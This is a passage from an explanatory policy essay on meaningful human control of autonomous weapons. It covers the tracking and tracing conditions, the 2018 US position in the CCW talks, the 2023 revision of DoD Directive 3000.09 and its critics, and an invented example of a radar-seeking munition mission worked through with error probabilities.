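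The first condition is *tracking*: the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on them. They adapt a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose that a commander relies on a system to tell whether there are children at a target. Two statements have to be true:

- If children were there, the system would report them.
- If no children were there, the system would not report any.

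The system's behaviour must also change when people's reasons change. If the presence of children is a reason to call off the attack, the system has to act on it.

These are claims about what would happen in other circumstances, so a good record is not enough to establish them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It did well only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and it would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf. A weapon could pass its trials in the same way, by responding to something that happened to accompany enemy vehicles on the test range.

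Tracking can support system-level control because the reasons a system must follow may be those of designers, programmers, legislators or policy-makers, and these can override the operator's wishes. A self-driving car should obey traffic law even if its driver has an eccentric view of the rules. Simplifying a system's surroundings can also improve tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for autonomous vehicles that cannot deal safely with cyclists. By the same reasoning, a battery that covers only empty sea has fewer morally important facts to respond to. Its design and operating limits might then track human reasons better than a tired operator who approves each shot from a misleading screen.

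They acknowledge that this does not settle which reasons are relevant, and people can disagree about that. In 2018, they also thought the critics were right that existing robots could not apply the law of war in the disorder of a modern battlefield.

The second condition, *tracing*, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand its capabilities and possible effects, and also understands that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. This is partly meant to prevent bad outcomes, because such a person has both the knowledge and the motive to stop them.

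Control can fail here even if everyone means well. Programmers may know the machine's limits but assume that the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander may accept that responsibility but overestimate the machine. Something close to this happened with the Patriot missile system in 2003. Hawley knew its dangers but didn't command a battery, and the crews trusted the system.

Tracing is the harder condition for the directive to satisfy, because the directive spreads decisions among many people. Each may understand a part, but tracing requires one person who understands enough of the whole. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagreed with critics who insist on a human decision shortly before each attack, but they also rejected the view that NATO's targeting procedures would be enough. A general would have to assess the weapon's lawfulness in the place where it would be used,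 its resistance to hacking, the operators' training and the chances of switching it off in time, and they doubted that commanders could currently do all this.

The use of a weapon can meet both conditions and still be wrong. A commander who knowingly sends an indiscriminate weapon on an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, which is why the commander is to blame.

### The American paper of August 2018

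By then, states had set up a formal expert group in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. On 28 August 2018 the United States submitted *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) to the group. The paper defended the directive's approach and explained the US objection to a standard of "human control".

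In the American view, the aim is for machines to carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. Control over a weapon can help with this, but it "is not, and should not be, an end in itself". The paper recommended that states share their practices and review weapons thoroughly, but opposed new international standards because technology might soon make them obsolete. Its case against a control requirement has three premises.

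#### The right level differs by weapon, setting and function

The United States described "appropriate" as a flexible term. It said the right amount of human judgment may differ between weapons, between kinds of warfare and even between functions of one weapon, and that less human involvement is sometimes better. The paper's examples were Patriot, the Aegis system on warships and Phalanx, a ship's gun for close defence, all of which can hit incoming missiles or other projectiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner.

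Article 36 had already considered the word "appropriate" and preferred "meaningful", partly because the latter is general and does not depend on context. It admitted that either word is vague until someone specifies the control required. It also accepted, in its rule of thumb about land and sea, that circumstances matter, so neither side disputes that the right level varies.

The American paper argued that manual controls differ too much between weapons for a common standard to be useful. That is a good objection to a standard for the controls themselves, but it has less force against a minimum requirement that somebody make an informed decision on each attack, because that requirement could apply to both a rifle and a missile battery.

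The United States does recognise a legal minimum. In its paper, it says that commanders using autonomous functions must make the judgments that distinction and proportionality require. The critics' best reply is that this minimum depends on the meaning of "attack", which autonomy may broaden.

Patriot is also an awkward example for the paper, which cites it first to argue for less human involvement and later to draw lessons about accidents. The paper concludes from the shootdowns that better training and closer adherence to procedures could prevent such mistakes, but Hawley's team had also blamed the weapon's design.

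#### Control over a machine is not judgment over force

To support its second premise, the United States described an operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but reflexively presses a button to approve whatever the weapon recommends. This operator exercises little or no judgment about the use of force. Automation, by contrast, can improve judgment by taking over basic tasks so that the operator has time to understand the wider situation.

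Critics had used almost the same example since 2013, and Roff and Moyes made it one of their two starting points. It is a strong argument against relying on approval of each action, but not against *meaningful* control, because the critics added that adjective to exclude the person at the button. The American paper says such an operator might have "meaningful control", which Article 36 denied.

Critics can also use the distinction to argue for control, since judgment may be useless without it. If a ceasefire begins while a weapon is out of radio contact and searching for targets, its commander may correctly judge that the attack should stop but have no way to stop it. Human Rights Watch thought the two terms might express the same idea, but that "control" was more likely to preserve a person's power to reverse a machine's decision.

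The American paper also uses a ceasefire as an example. It says an attack on an authorised target could become an unintended engagement if the facts have changed significantly since the authorisation. Its remedy is the directive's time limit on engagements. That limit is a form of control over the weapon, so the American position depends on control more than its wording suggests.

Israel also preferred "judgment" and took the argument further. According to Human Rights Watch, Israel's view was that people already exercise appropriate judgment when they design, test and deploy a weapon, so a separate requirement of meaningful control is unnecessary. This amounts to relying on system-level control alone, which works badly in cases like the ceasefire unless the operating limits are tight.

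#### More manual control can give worse results

The third premise concerns outcomes. The United States cited an Air Force system that has helped prevent crashes by briefly taking control from the pilot when an aircraft is about to hit the ground. The paper also mentioned Hellfire and Javelin missiles, which home in on targets that people have identified, and the SMArt 155 shell, which finds its own targets within an area. It argued that sensors and programming make such weapons better at carrying out their users' intentions.

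Human Rights Watch replied that most of these benefits do not require a weapon to choose its own targets. A semi-autonomous missile can be just as precise when a person selects the target, a remotely operated aircraft keeps its crew out of danger, and automatic defences can counter incoming missiles. It also warned that the speed of autonomous weapons might escalate a conflict before anyone had considered the political consequences.

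The premise is true to the extent that people are sometimes worse than machines at a task. But some of the examples are stronger evidence than others. An aircraft's computer has an uncontroversial goal and an obstacle that is fairly easy to recognise, so its success is poor evidence that a weapon can tell a fighter from a civilian. Missile defence is better evidence, but mainly for weapons that target missiles. The SMArt 155 is closest to the disputed cases, but the American paper gives no error rates for it. Whether less human control improves results has to be shown for each weapon in the conditions where it will operate.

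### Whether a machine may decide to kill a person

The American paper also argued that using a technology that advances the values of the law of war, such as the protection of civilians, is likely to be more ethical than refraining. Some critics reject this reasoning for weapons that select people as targets. They think a machine should not decide to kill a person even if it makes fewer mistakes than a soldier.

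Human Rights Watch argued from dignity roughly as follows. Every person has a worth that others must respect. A decision to kill someone is therefore so grave that whoever makes it must be able to understand the value of a life and what its loss means. A machine understands neither, so letting it make the decision denies the victim the respect owed to a human being, even if the victim is a lawful target. Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had made the same argument in 2013, saying that machines "lack morality and mortality".

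A separate argument concerns compassion. Soldiers are often reluctant to kill, and may refuse an order to fire on their own people, whereas a machine has no such inhibitions. Unlike the argument from dignity, this one depends on which emotions prevail in soldiers, who also kill out of fear and anger. Human Rights Watch granted that this objection had some merit.

Many people share the intuition. Human Rights Watch cites a 2015 survey of 1,002 people from 54 countries, in which 56% opposed the development and use of these weapons. The most common first reason, given by 34% of all respondents, was that humans should always make decisions about life and death. *Ethics and Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2018), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), also held that human control is necessary for ethical as well as legal reasons. These views explain why better test results did not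 end the dispute, though they do not prove that the argument is sound.

The strongest American response was to deny that the machine decides anything. The United States argued that machines are not "intervening moral agents", and that a shell that "selects" a vehicle matching its program is carrying out the decision of the person who fired it. Article 36 agreed that machines are not agents, and criticised diplomats for asking whether machines could "follow the law". If machines are not agents, it is misleading to say that one decided to kill someone, and the objection has to be that no human decided to kill that particular person.

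In that form, the dignity argument may apply equally to artillery. Artillery crews have long killed people they never saw or identified, and few critics of autonomous weapons consider all artillery an affront to dignity. A critic could answer that the crew, or whoever directs its fire, has judged a particular place at a particular time, while an autonomous weapon applies a description, perhaps a shape or biometric data, to anyone who later comes within range. Article 36 asked in 2013 whether mechanically applying broad parameters in this way was consistent with human dignity. The difference is real but partly one of degree, since limiting an autonomous weapon to a small area and a short time brings the commander's decision closer to the artillery crew's.

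The argument from dignity is therefore strongest against a weapon that hunts individual people over a wide area for a long time. It does not directly apply to a battery that shoots down unmanned missiles. It is also weaker when a person would have had no time to think, since Heyns objected to losing a moment of deliberation "in those cases where it may be feasible".

Under the 2012 directive, a weapon's ability to select people as targets was a reason for closer scrutiny. If the argument from dignity is correct, no amount of testing or senior review can make such a weapon acceptable. The American paper did not really answer this argument, which concerns how someone comes to be killed, because it judged the ethics of a weapon largely by its effects.

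The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Risks of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* reports that virtually every delegation at the August 2018 meeting affirmed that humans should keep ultimate control over weapons. The delegations could agree on no further action except more talks in 2019, and the United States and Russia were among the few that opposed any new measures. ICRAC (2018) welcomed what it saw as a move away from broad terms such as "appropriate human judgement", but the United States kept the term. In a later submission to the group, the United States (2020) listed among the uses of autonomy engaging specific targets that the commander or operator did not know of when activating the weapon.

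## The 2023 directive: approval before development and before fielding

When the Pentagon released the new directive in January 2023, Michael Horowitz, whose office led the rewrite, told reporters it was "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment stayed the same. Most of the changes are procedural and cover who has to sign, what they check, which weapons can skip the process, and what happens when someone later alters a weapon.

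Horowitz later called the revision "mostly a good governance move" in CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), a transcript of his conversation with Gregory Allen. Since 2012 the department had reorganised itself, adopted ethical principles for AI and created the post of chief digital and AI officer. The war in Ukraine had also shown how easily jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. Allen remarked that a drone without that link is useless unless it is autonomous.

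### What testing has to establish

Paragraph 1.2.a of the Department of Defense's text opens with the core rule, that designers must leave room for appropriate levels of human judgment. It then requires testing, training, doctrine and tactics to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will:

- function as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes practicable countermeasures
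- complete its engagements within a time, an area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intended
- be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures

A weapon that cannot keep to these limits must stop or ask its operator, but it can ask only if it has a working radio link. For example, a commander might send a munition to search ten kilometres of coast for half an hour. If time runs out, the munition can ask for an extension, but if the enemy is jamming the radio, it can only stop. Jamming of satellite navigation is a harder problem, because the munition might leave the area without detecting that it has. The rule doesn't mention this case, but tests against realistic countermeasures ought to include it.

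The limits now cover area as well as time, so Scharre (2023) concludes in *NOTEWORTHY*, a paragraph-by-paragraph commentary on the new text, that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in either. But the directive sets no maximum. If a commander intends a weapon to patrol a whole sea for a month, the weapon complies as long as it stays within that area and time.

The directive defines "minimise" as reaching an acceptable level of risk, not the lowest possible one. Scharre notes that this definition is new. The directive gives no figure for this level, but it requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. It also ties the standard of testing to the harm that an unintended engagement could do, so a jammer that might disable the wrong radio should need less rigorous testing than a missile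 that might hit the wrong ship.

In 2012 the same measures had to "ensure" these results. Scharre calls the 2023 wording, "sufficient confidence", a softer requirement. Human Rights Watch, which reviewed the new text with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, complained that the phrase appears six times. It worried that a weapon might count as robust simply because somebody had tested it. Testing can't ensure these results, since no trial can cover every tactic of an enemy that nobody has fought yet, but under the new wording somebody has to decide how much confidence is enough.

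### Who approves, and when

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. In 2012 one under secretary covered both of those jobs, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs signed instead of the vice chairman.

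In the largest weapons programmes, formal development begins at "Milestone B", a decision point in the department's purchasing process. In other programmes, it begins after the preliminary design review at the end of the phase for maturing the technology and reducing its risks. Before then, engineers can do research, build prototypes and run experiments without the three officials' approval. Horowitz lists the belief that this early work needs approval among the myths that he thinks have slowed the military down.

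The 2023 directive makes it harder to avoid the second approval, the one before fielding, by relabelling a weapon. The 2012 text did not define fielding. The new definition applies however the department acquires the weapon, so a "prototype" that goes to a unit for operational use counts as fielded.

Scharre writes that under the old directive it wasn't clear how to start a review, or whom to ask whether a weapon needed one. Requests now go to the under secretary for policy. A new Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group advises the services and supports the three officials, but does not make decisions. Its members come from offices responsible for testing, law, AI, purchasing and military planning, and all must be government employees or serving members of the armed forces.

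Under the new text, the department's purchasing rules must also require programmes to document any claim that a weapon is exempt from review, ideally once before development and again before fielding. Scharre compares this to adding a box to tick. Previously, a weapon could go through the purchasing process without anyone asking whether the directive required a review.

### The two checklists

At each stage the officials must verify seven things. The table groups them by subject.

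| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design has the capabilities needed for appropriate levels of judgment, given how planners expect to use the weapon | Trials have demonstrated that the weapon, its controls, doctrine, tactics and training allow such judgment and lawful, careful use |
| Time and area | The design keeps engagements within the intended limits, or makes the weapon stop or ask | No separate check |
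| People and objects that are not targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for risks to them | No separate check |
| Failure and tampering | The design addresses and minimises failures | Engineers have put the safeguards in place, and a monitoring regime exists |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions | Tests assess performance under those conditions, and have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
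| Training | No separate check | Operators and commanders have adequate training and doctrine, and use them to understand the weapon's limits |
| Controls | No separate check | Trained operators can readily understand the controls, see the weapon's status and turn functions on and off |
| AI, if the weapon uses it | Plans exist to follow the department's AI principles | Deployment and use will follow those principles |
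| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the legal review |

A design team can pass the first check on human judgment with a proposed screen layout and an account of how a commander would plan a mission. For the second, the department needs evidence from the finished weapon, its controls and its training. The legal review also has to wait, because lawyers can draw only limited conclusions about a weapon before anyone has measured its accuracy.

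The Department of Defense's 2012 directive listed five checks before development and six before fielding. The 2023 directive added a check on AI at both stages and a check on risks to non-targets before development. Scharre considers the non-target check important because the main worry about a weapon that picks its own targets is that it will pick the wrong ones. However, that check and the one on time and area appear only on the pre-development list. The general rule still requires confidence about time and area before anyone uses the weapon, but the officials who approve fielding have no separate item reminding them to ask for results on time and area or on risks to non-targets.

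The testing item also requires less than the department's announcement suggested. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* lists a requirement that a weapon "has demonstrated appropriate performance" under realistic conditions. The directive's checklist requires only that tests "assess" performance and sets no pass mark, so the three officials have to decide whether the results are good enough.

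In January 2024, while still at the Pentagon, Horowitz called getting the approvals "a huge bureaucratic lift". In 2025 he called the review "a simple checklist, based on rules that already exist", and said any weapon should be able to meet its requirements. Both descriptions can be right. The department already tests weapons and reviews their legality, so most of the checks repeat existing duties. The extra work is assembling the evidence for several of the department's most senior people and persuading all of them to approve.

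### Which weapons can skip the review

Four groups of weapons need only the ordinary approvals:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the department means them to work autonomously.
2. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases with people on them, or crewed ships and vehicles, against sudden or very heavy attacks. They may select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment and not people.
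3. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again against materiel targets only.
4. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets.

These exemptions apply only to the senior review. An exempt weapon still has to satisfy the directive's rules on testing, controls, training and legal review.

The exemption for drones and other uncrewed vehicles is new, and the one for bases and crewed vehicles is wider than in 2012. Scharre explains that under the old text, the defensive weapon had to be in the same place as the people it protected, who could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Now the weapon may be somewhere else, connected by a network. Its operator then needs the connection to stop it, and an enemy is likely to attack that connection at the same time as the base. The directive partly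 addresses this by requiring, in its definition of an operator-supervised weapon, that operators can stop engagements even when the weapon fails. A weapon that an enemy could easily cut off from its operator would arguably not meet that definition, and so would not qualify for the exemption.

The new exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is looser still because, as Scharre points out, it does not require the weapon to be for local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks. A supervised gun guarding an uncrewed boat could therefore be exempt from the review even if the boat's likely attackers are few and slow, when an operator might well have time to choose each target.

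Limiting these exemptions to materiel targets still leaves people at risk. Scharre's examples of such targets include aircraft and vehicles, which often have people inside. The Tornado and the F/A-18 that Patriot shot down in 2003 were both materiel in this sense. The limit does exclude weapons that target individual people from the exemptions.

The 2023 text drops the 2012 rule that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms must not select new targets after losing contact with their operators. A drone intended to choose its own targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode, so it needs the review unless another exemption fits. But the old rule required designers to prevent that behaviour, whereas the new exemption depends on what they intend.

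### Three weapons on the flow chart

The directive now includes a flow chart of these rules. It starts with whether an earlier senior approval covers the weapon, or whether the department intends to use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon, and then goes through the other three exemptions in turn. The weapon goes through the ordinary process if any answer is "yes", and to the three officials if every answer is "no".

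**A supervised ship-defence gun.** The US Navy has used Phalanx since 1980. According to Horowitz, a person normally controls the gun directly but can switch on an automatic mode when there are too many incoming threats for a person to handle. Ships in the Red Sea have used it against Houthi missiles. The automatic mode makes Phalanx an autonomous weapon, so the answer to the first question is no, assuming no earlier approval covers it. The answer to the second is yes, because an operator supervises the gun as it protects a crewed ship from fast or massed missile and aircraft attacks. Phalanx therefore needs no senior review.

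Horowitz explains the exemption by calling Phalanx "purely defensive", but a defensive purpose is not enough for an exemption. A version that selected people as targets, or that ran with nobody able to intervene, would need approval from the three officials even if it stayed on its ship. Commanders also need senior approval before using an exempt weapon outside the terms of its exemption.

A soldier picks out a tank through the sight, the missile locks on to it, and the soldier fires. The missile is a semi-autonomous weapon, so it exits the flow chart at the first question.

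The classification is less obvious if the missile locks on only after launch. A soldier behind a hill might fire towards a tank that a scout has reported, and the missile's seeker would switch on near the end of the flight. The directive treats this missile as semi-autonomous if the soldiers' tactics maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the chosen tank. So the missile's category depends partly on how people use it. If a different vehicle has driven into the seeker's view by the time it switches on, the missile may hit the wrong target, but that mistake doesn't make it an autonomous weapon.

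Just Security describes an attack near this boundary, in which Ukraine sent small drones against airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025. Operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens, but if a drone lost the radio signal, it could continue by using computer vision to identify and prioritise targets. Under the directive's definitions, the operators' selection would make the drones semi-autonomous if each group was specific enough. Permission to attack any bomber on the airfield would be harder to classify, because it combines a general class of target with one particular place.

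Scharre thinks the new definition of "specific target group" is the most significant clarification in the directive, because it determines how much a weapon can do before it counts as autonomous. If the soldier behind the hill set the same missile to find any tank of a certain model, it would need the senior review.

A munition that searches an area for any radar of a given type, like the Israeli Harpy, is autonomous because its operator chooses the area and the type of radar but no particular radar. None of the exemptions fits, because the munition attacks enemy equipment instead of defending a base or a vehicle, and it does so with an explosive. The three officials therefore have to approve it before development and again before fielding.

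Their checklist would raise some difficult questions about this munition. An enemy might switch its radars off, or set up decoys that transmit the same signal. A civilian airport might use similar equipment. A real military radar might stand beside a block of flats, so the munition could identify its target correctly and still do unacceptable harm. Designers could respond by shortening the search, avoiding built-up areas or making the munition abort when signals are ambiguous. Horowitz argues that autonomous weapons are easier to justify the "cleaner" the battlefield is. By that argument, this munition would be easier to justify over open sea than over a city.

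The munition would still need the review if it also had a mode for attacking one radar that an operator had already picked, because a single autonomous mode is enough to require it. Removing the search mode would exempt the munition, but that mode is the main reason to buy it.

### The waiver for urgent need

In cases of "urgent military need", any one of the four officials who take part in the two reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the requirements. Scharre calls this an "escape clause" from the approval process. The 2012 text joined the officials' titles with "and", and the 2023 text uses "or", so they apparently no longer have to agree before making the request.

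The 2023 waiver also drops the 2012 exception for the legal review. The change is smaller than it looks, because a separate part of the directive still requires the services to carry out legal reviews, and the waiver doesn't cover that part or the general rules on testing. A weapon with a waiver therefore still needs legal review and testing, but the three officials no longer have to verify that either is finished.

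The directive does not define "urgent" or set an expiry date for waivers. This makes the waiver most useful to a commander during a war, when new weapons are also likely to have had the least testing.

### When somebody changes the weapon

Before the rewrite, Allen asked in CSIS's 2022 article whether every software update would send a weapon back to the beginning of the review. The question is pressing for machine-learning systems, which may perform worse as conditions change unless developers update them by retraining them on new data. Allen feared that repeated reviews would become an impossible barrier. He suggested that officials approve the process for collecting data and testing updates, and list in advance the new features that would require another review.

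The 2023 directive takes a different route. An approved weapon needs a new review, before development and again before fielding, if it differs substantially from the approved version in any of five respects:

- its algorithms
- its intended missions
- its intended operating environments
- its intended targets
- the countermeasures that its designers expect from an enemy

The difference must also be large enough to put the weapon outside the scope of the original approval. Better data about radars that the munition already attacks would probably not meet this test, but adding a new class of radar or moving the search from the sea to a city might. "Substantially" is open to interpretation, so much depends on how the officials worded the first approval. A detailed description of the permitted updates would come close to what Allen proposed, while a loose one could let a weapon change a good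 deal over the years without another review.

If engineers add an autonomous mode to an existing weapon that had none, a separate rule requires senior review of the new version unless it fits an exemption. Kahn notes that this applies even if the original has been in service for years. Human Rights Watch thought the rules on modification might answer a complaint about early armed drones. These drones first flew as unarmed surveillance aircraft and, according to critics, escaped proper review when they got weapons.

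Updates too small to require a new review must still be tested. Once a weapon has passed its initial operational testing, testers must check that later changes have not weakened its critical safety features. They also look for new operating states (new combinations of settings and conditions the weapon can be in) and for changes in how it moves between states. The F/A-18 shootdown shows why these transitions matter. In Hawley's account, an order meant only to ready the launchers caused one to fire.

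The 2012 directive required regression testing, in which testers rerun earlier tests after an update to see whether anything has stopped working. The new text instead calls for the best available methods and lets the director of operational test and evaluation decide on the extra tests for each new state. Scharre approves of this flexibility because the technology changes quickly. The flexibility also gives the director more room to order less testing.

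Before fielding, the officials must verify that a monitoring regime exists to catch changes in the operating environment, the incoming data and the way people use the weapon, because these can change even when the weapon doesn't. A ship's gun that passed its tests in the open ocean might later guard a strait full of small civilian aircraft. Even with the same software, the old test results would be little evidence of how it would perform there. The Patriot system had a similar problem in the crowded skies over Iraq.

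The fielding checklist includes a demonstration of rapid reprogramming, so that engineers can quickly correct faults found through monitoring. This requirement conflicts with the one for retesting. A patch that engineers write overnight may need weeks of trials, and until those are over the commander has to choose between a weapon with a known fault and one with an untested repair. The directive doesn't specify which to prefer. Sometimes the commander can switch off the faulty function instead, and one of the AI principles requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

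### Arguments over the wording

Some of the wording changes that Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic objected to matter less than others. Scharre dismissed the change from "human operator" to "operator", joking that no one need worry about "bots controlling bots", since an operator is by definition a person. The new text also replaces "shall" with "will". A Pentagon official told civil-society groups that this only followed the department's style guide, which rules out "shall".

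The 2012 directive warned of failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", while the 2023 directive refers to unauthorised parties "interfering with the operation of the system". The official said the department had removed "control" for technical accuracy and because people kept asking how it differed from "judgment". Human Rights Watch wanted to keep the word because it covers both the mental decision and the physical ability to act on it.

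The deleted phrase, though, was about hackers and other intruders, not how closely an operator should supervise an attack. "Interfering" may even cover more, since an intruder can disrupt a weapon without taking it over. The directive also still uses "control" where it matters most, in the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which requires operators to retain control over the choice of targets. The deletion is therefore better evidence about American diplomacy than about how the weapons will behave.

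Another dispute concerns the definition of unintended engagements. The old definition covered force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators had not meant to target, and the new one covers force "against" them. Human Rights Watch feared that the department would now ignore a strike that hit its intended target but also wrecked nearby civilian infrastructure. The official replied that the aim was to broaden the definition. The new definition also includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage, which would cover at least the worst cases of this kind, although its opening wording looks narrower.

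### What the critics wanted instead

The critics also thought the directive left too much to the department's discretion. It still doesn't define an "appropriate level" of human judgment or specify who decides what is appropriate. The reviews are not public, and at the briefing the official would not discuss whether any particular weapon had gone through one. Human Rights Watch asked for transparent reviews and limited use of the waiver. The directive doesn't require the department to publish its approvals or waivers, so outsiders are unlikely to learn what the three officials accept as "appropriate".

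The critics also pointed out that the directive covers only the Defense Department, so it does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones, or police and border forces. It allows exports under existing rules, and the United States would no longer have exclusive control of the exported weapons.

Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic argued that the directive could make it easier to develop autonomous weapons. That is plausible, and Horowitz would be unlikely to dispute it, since he wanted to remove confusion that was holding back development. A clear procedure helps programmes that can pass the checks as well as stopping those that can't. But the clinic's summary repeats the misunderstanding of 2012 by describing senior approval as a "waiver", as if the directive began with a ban.

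Horowitz answers the worry about discretion in two ways. First, he says that even without a formal definition, appropriate judgment requires an informed human decision before the use of force, so that somebody is accountable and the attack complies with the law. This rules out a weapon that nobody has authorised, but it doesn't settle how much the person must know or how long the decision may remain valid. Second, he points to the department's incentives, saying in the 2024 interview that an unsafe or unpredictable weapon "doesn't work" and that nobody wants weapons to work more than the department does.

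The incentive protects some people better than others. An army has a strong reason to fix a missile that misses enemy tanks or hits its own aircraft. It may be slower to fix one that hits the tanks but kills civilians around them, because the weapon still served its military purpose. Even with friendly aircraft in danger, the army kept trusting Patriot's automatic mode for years after Hawley had warned about it.

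Human Rights Watch wanted better procedures, but it also called for bans on weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control, and on autonomous weapons that target people. Other autonomous weapons would be legal only under meaningful human control. The directive contains neither ban. It treats weapons that target people more strictly mainly by not exempting them from senior review, but the three officials could still approve one, or the deputy secretary could waive their review.

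Horowitz doubts that such a weapon would pass soon. He finds it easier to imagine a convincing demonstration with enemy ships or planes than with individual people, especially if the weapon has to judge whether someone is a combatant. A weapon that could not comply with the law of war would fail its legal review. But his doubt is about the technology, and it may no longer hold as the software improves. Good enough test results could one day get the weapon approved under the directive, but not under the ban that Human Rights Watch wants.

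## From approved weapon to use: what commanders and operators still decide

After the three officials approve a weapon for fielding, it goes to people who took no part in the review. Suppose the radar-hunting munition has passed both stages and a unit overseas now has it. Somebody there has to decide whether to launch it on a particular night, over what ground and for how long.

### The duties that come with the weapon

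The Department of Defense gives most of the duties in the field to combatant commanders, the senior officers who run American operations in a region or in a domain such as space. There are 11 combatant commands, and in September 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for a twelfth, as Peniston (2026) reported in *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*.

Under the 2023 directive, combatant commanders must use a weapon in keeping with its design, testing, certification, operator training, doctrine and approval. The approval includes the weapon's category, so a commander who receives a drone approved as semi-autonomous can't simply order the crew to let it pick its own targets.

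Commanders may be stricter than the directive and require a person to confirm every target. They can do this through rules of engagement, the orders that set out when troops may use force.

The military service that owns the weapon must certify the operators' training, and its periodic reviews of that training must cover what an enemy might do to the weapon. The combatant commander who sends the crew into battle isn't responsible for that certification. In Iraq in 2003, for example, the Army had trained the Patriot crews, but Central Command was running the war.

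The directive requires commanders and operators to use "appropriate care" but does not define it. The phrase presumably means different things for a general who authorises a week of searches and a sergeant who launches one munition. The general can ask whether the test results apply to the coast to be searched, and the sergeant can check that the crew has entered the right coordinates.

### Who decides what in an air strike

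Merel Ekelhof, who wrote *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, studied military targeting through exercises, courses and conversations with more than 50 practitioners. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's blog, she follows an F-16 pilot who has to bomb a military compound at night in thick cloud and heavy rain.

Before take-off the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of the harm to civilians, a recommended mix of bombs, the aim points and a weather forecast. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already approved the target. The pilot loads the coordinates and flies within range, but the weather hides the compound. The aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bomb, the pilot presses the switch, and the bomb steers itself by satellite. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or analyses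 the law. If the risk to civilians and friendly forces is low, the pilot may not have to ask for permission in flight.

Ekelhof would ask whether the military organisation as a whole controls the critical decisions. In her account, many people share control over those decisions, and some do their part before anyone has chosen a weapon. A targeting officer may approve the compound without knowing whether a bomb, a missile or a raid will follow. She therefore thinks that whether pressing that switch counts as meaningful human control may be the wrong question.

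This is good evidence against judging a strike only by what the last person in the chain knows. It is weaker support for autonomous weapons, because somebody had studied this compound before the pilot took off. With the radar-hunting munition, the staff study a type of radar and a piece of ground, but nobody studies the individual radar the munition will hit. Distributing control among many people doesn't make up for this unless one of them has judged what could happen anywhere in the search area.

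### Forty minutes over a coast

This mission and its numbers are invented. American aircraft will cross an enemy coast at 3 a.m. The enemy has mobile air-defence radars that transmit for a few minutes and then move. Intelligence staff believe at least two are in a 20 by 20 km square, but cannot say where. The commander wants one munition to search the square from 2.30 to 3.10 a.m.

The munition detects radar signals and compares them with a library. It has a radio link to its operator but no camera, and its warhead is dangerous to people within 50 metres. The senior officials approved it for use against two models of air-defence radar, over sea and thinly populated land, in searches of up to an hour.

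#### What the commander has to know

The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* points out that the law already requires a commander to know the geography, have reliable intelligence about the target and understand the weapon's effects before any attack. For this munition, that knowledge has to hold across 400 square kilometres for 40 minutes. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that commanders must assess every possible strike in advance, wherever and whenever it might happen, and allow for foreseeable changes, which it considers possible only under strict limits.

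*Civilians.* A town with a fishing harbour fills one corner of the square, and farms are scattered over the rest. The commander needs to know both where people live and where a radar truck might park. If a truck parks in an empty school yard at 2.30 in the morning, a strike on it could still harm people in the full houses beside the yard. The staff must find the places where a strike would do excessive harm even if it hit a real radar.

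In trials, the munition mistook a civilian radar for a listed radar in 1 of every 200 encounters. The staff count ten civilian radars in the square, eight of them in the harbour. If the munition meets each once and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9%. Redrawing the map to exclude the harbour leaves two civilian radars and cuts the chance to about 1%, without any change to the software.

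*Decoys.* The trial figure is a poor guide to how the munition will perform against an enemy who tries to fool it. A cheap transmitter that copies the radar's signal could draw the munition to an empty field, wasting it, or to the roof of a clinic, killing patients. The commander needs intelligence on whether the enemy uses such decoys and test results on how the munition responds to them. The directive lists decoys and spoofing among the causes of failure, so a strike on the clinic may count as a failure even if the software did what its programmers intended.

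#### What limits the commander sets

The commander removes a 6 by 6 km corner containing the town and harbour, which leaves 364 square kilometres. The corner includes a margin because the munition can't locate a transmitter exactly. Reports of decoys in the farming villages would be a reason to remove the villages too, or to cancel the mission.

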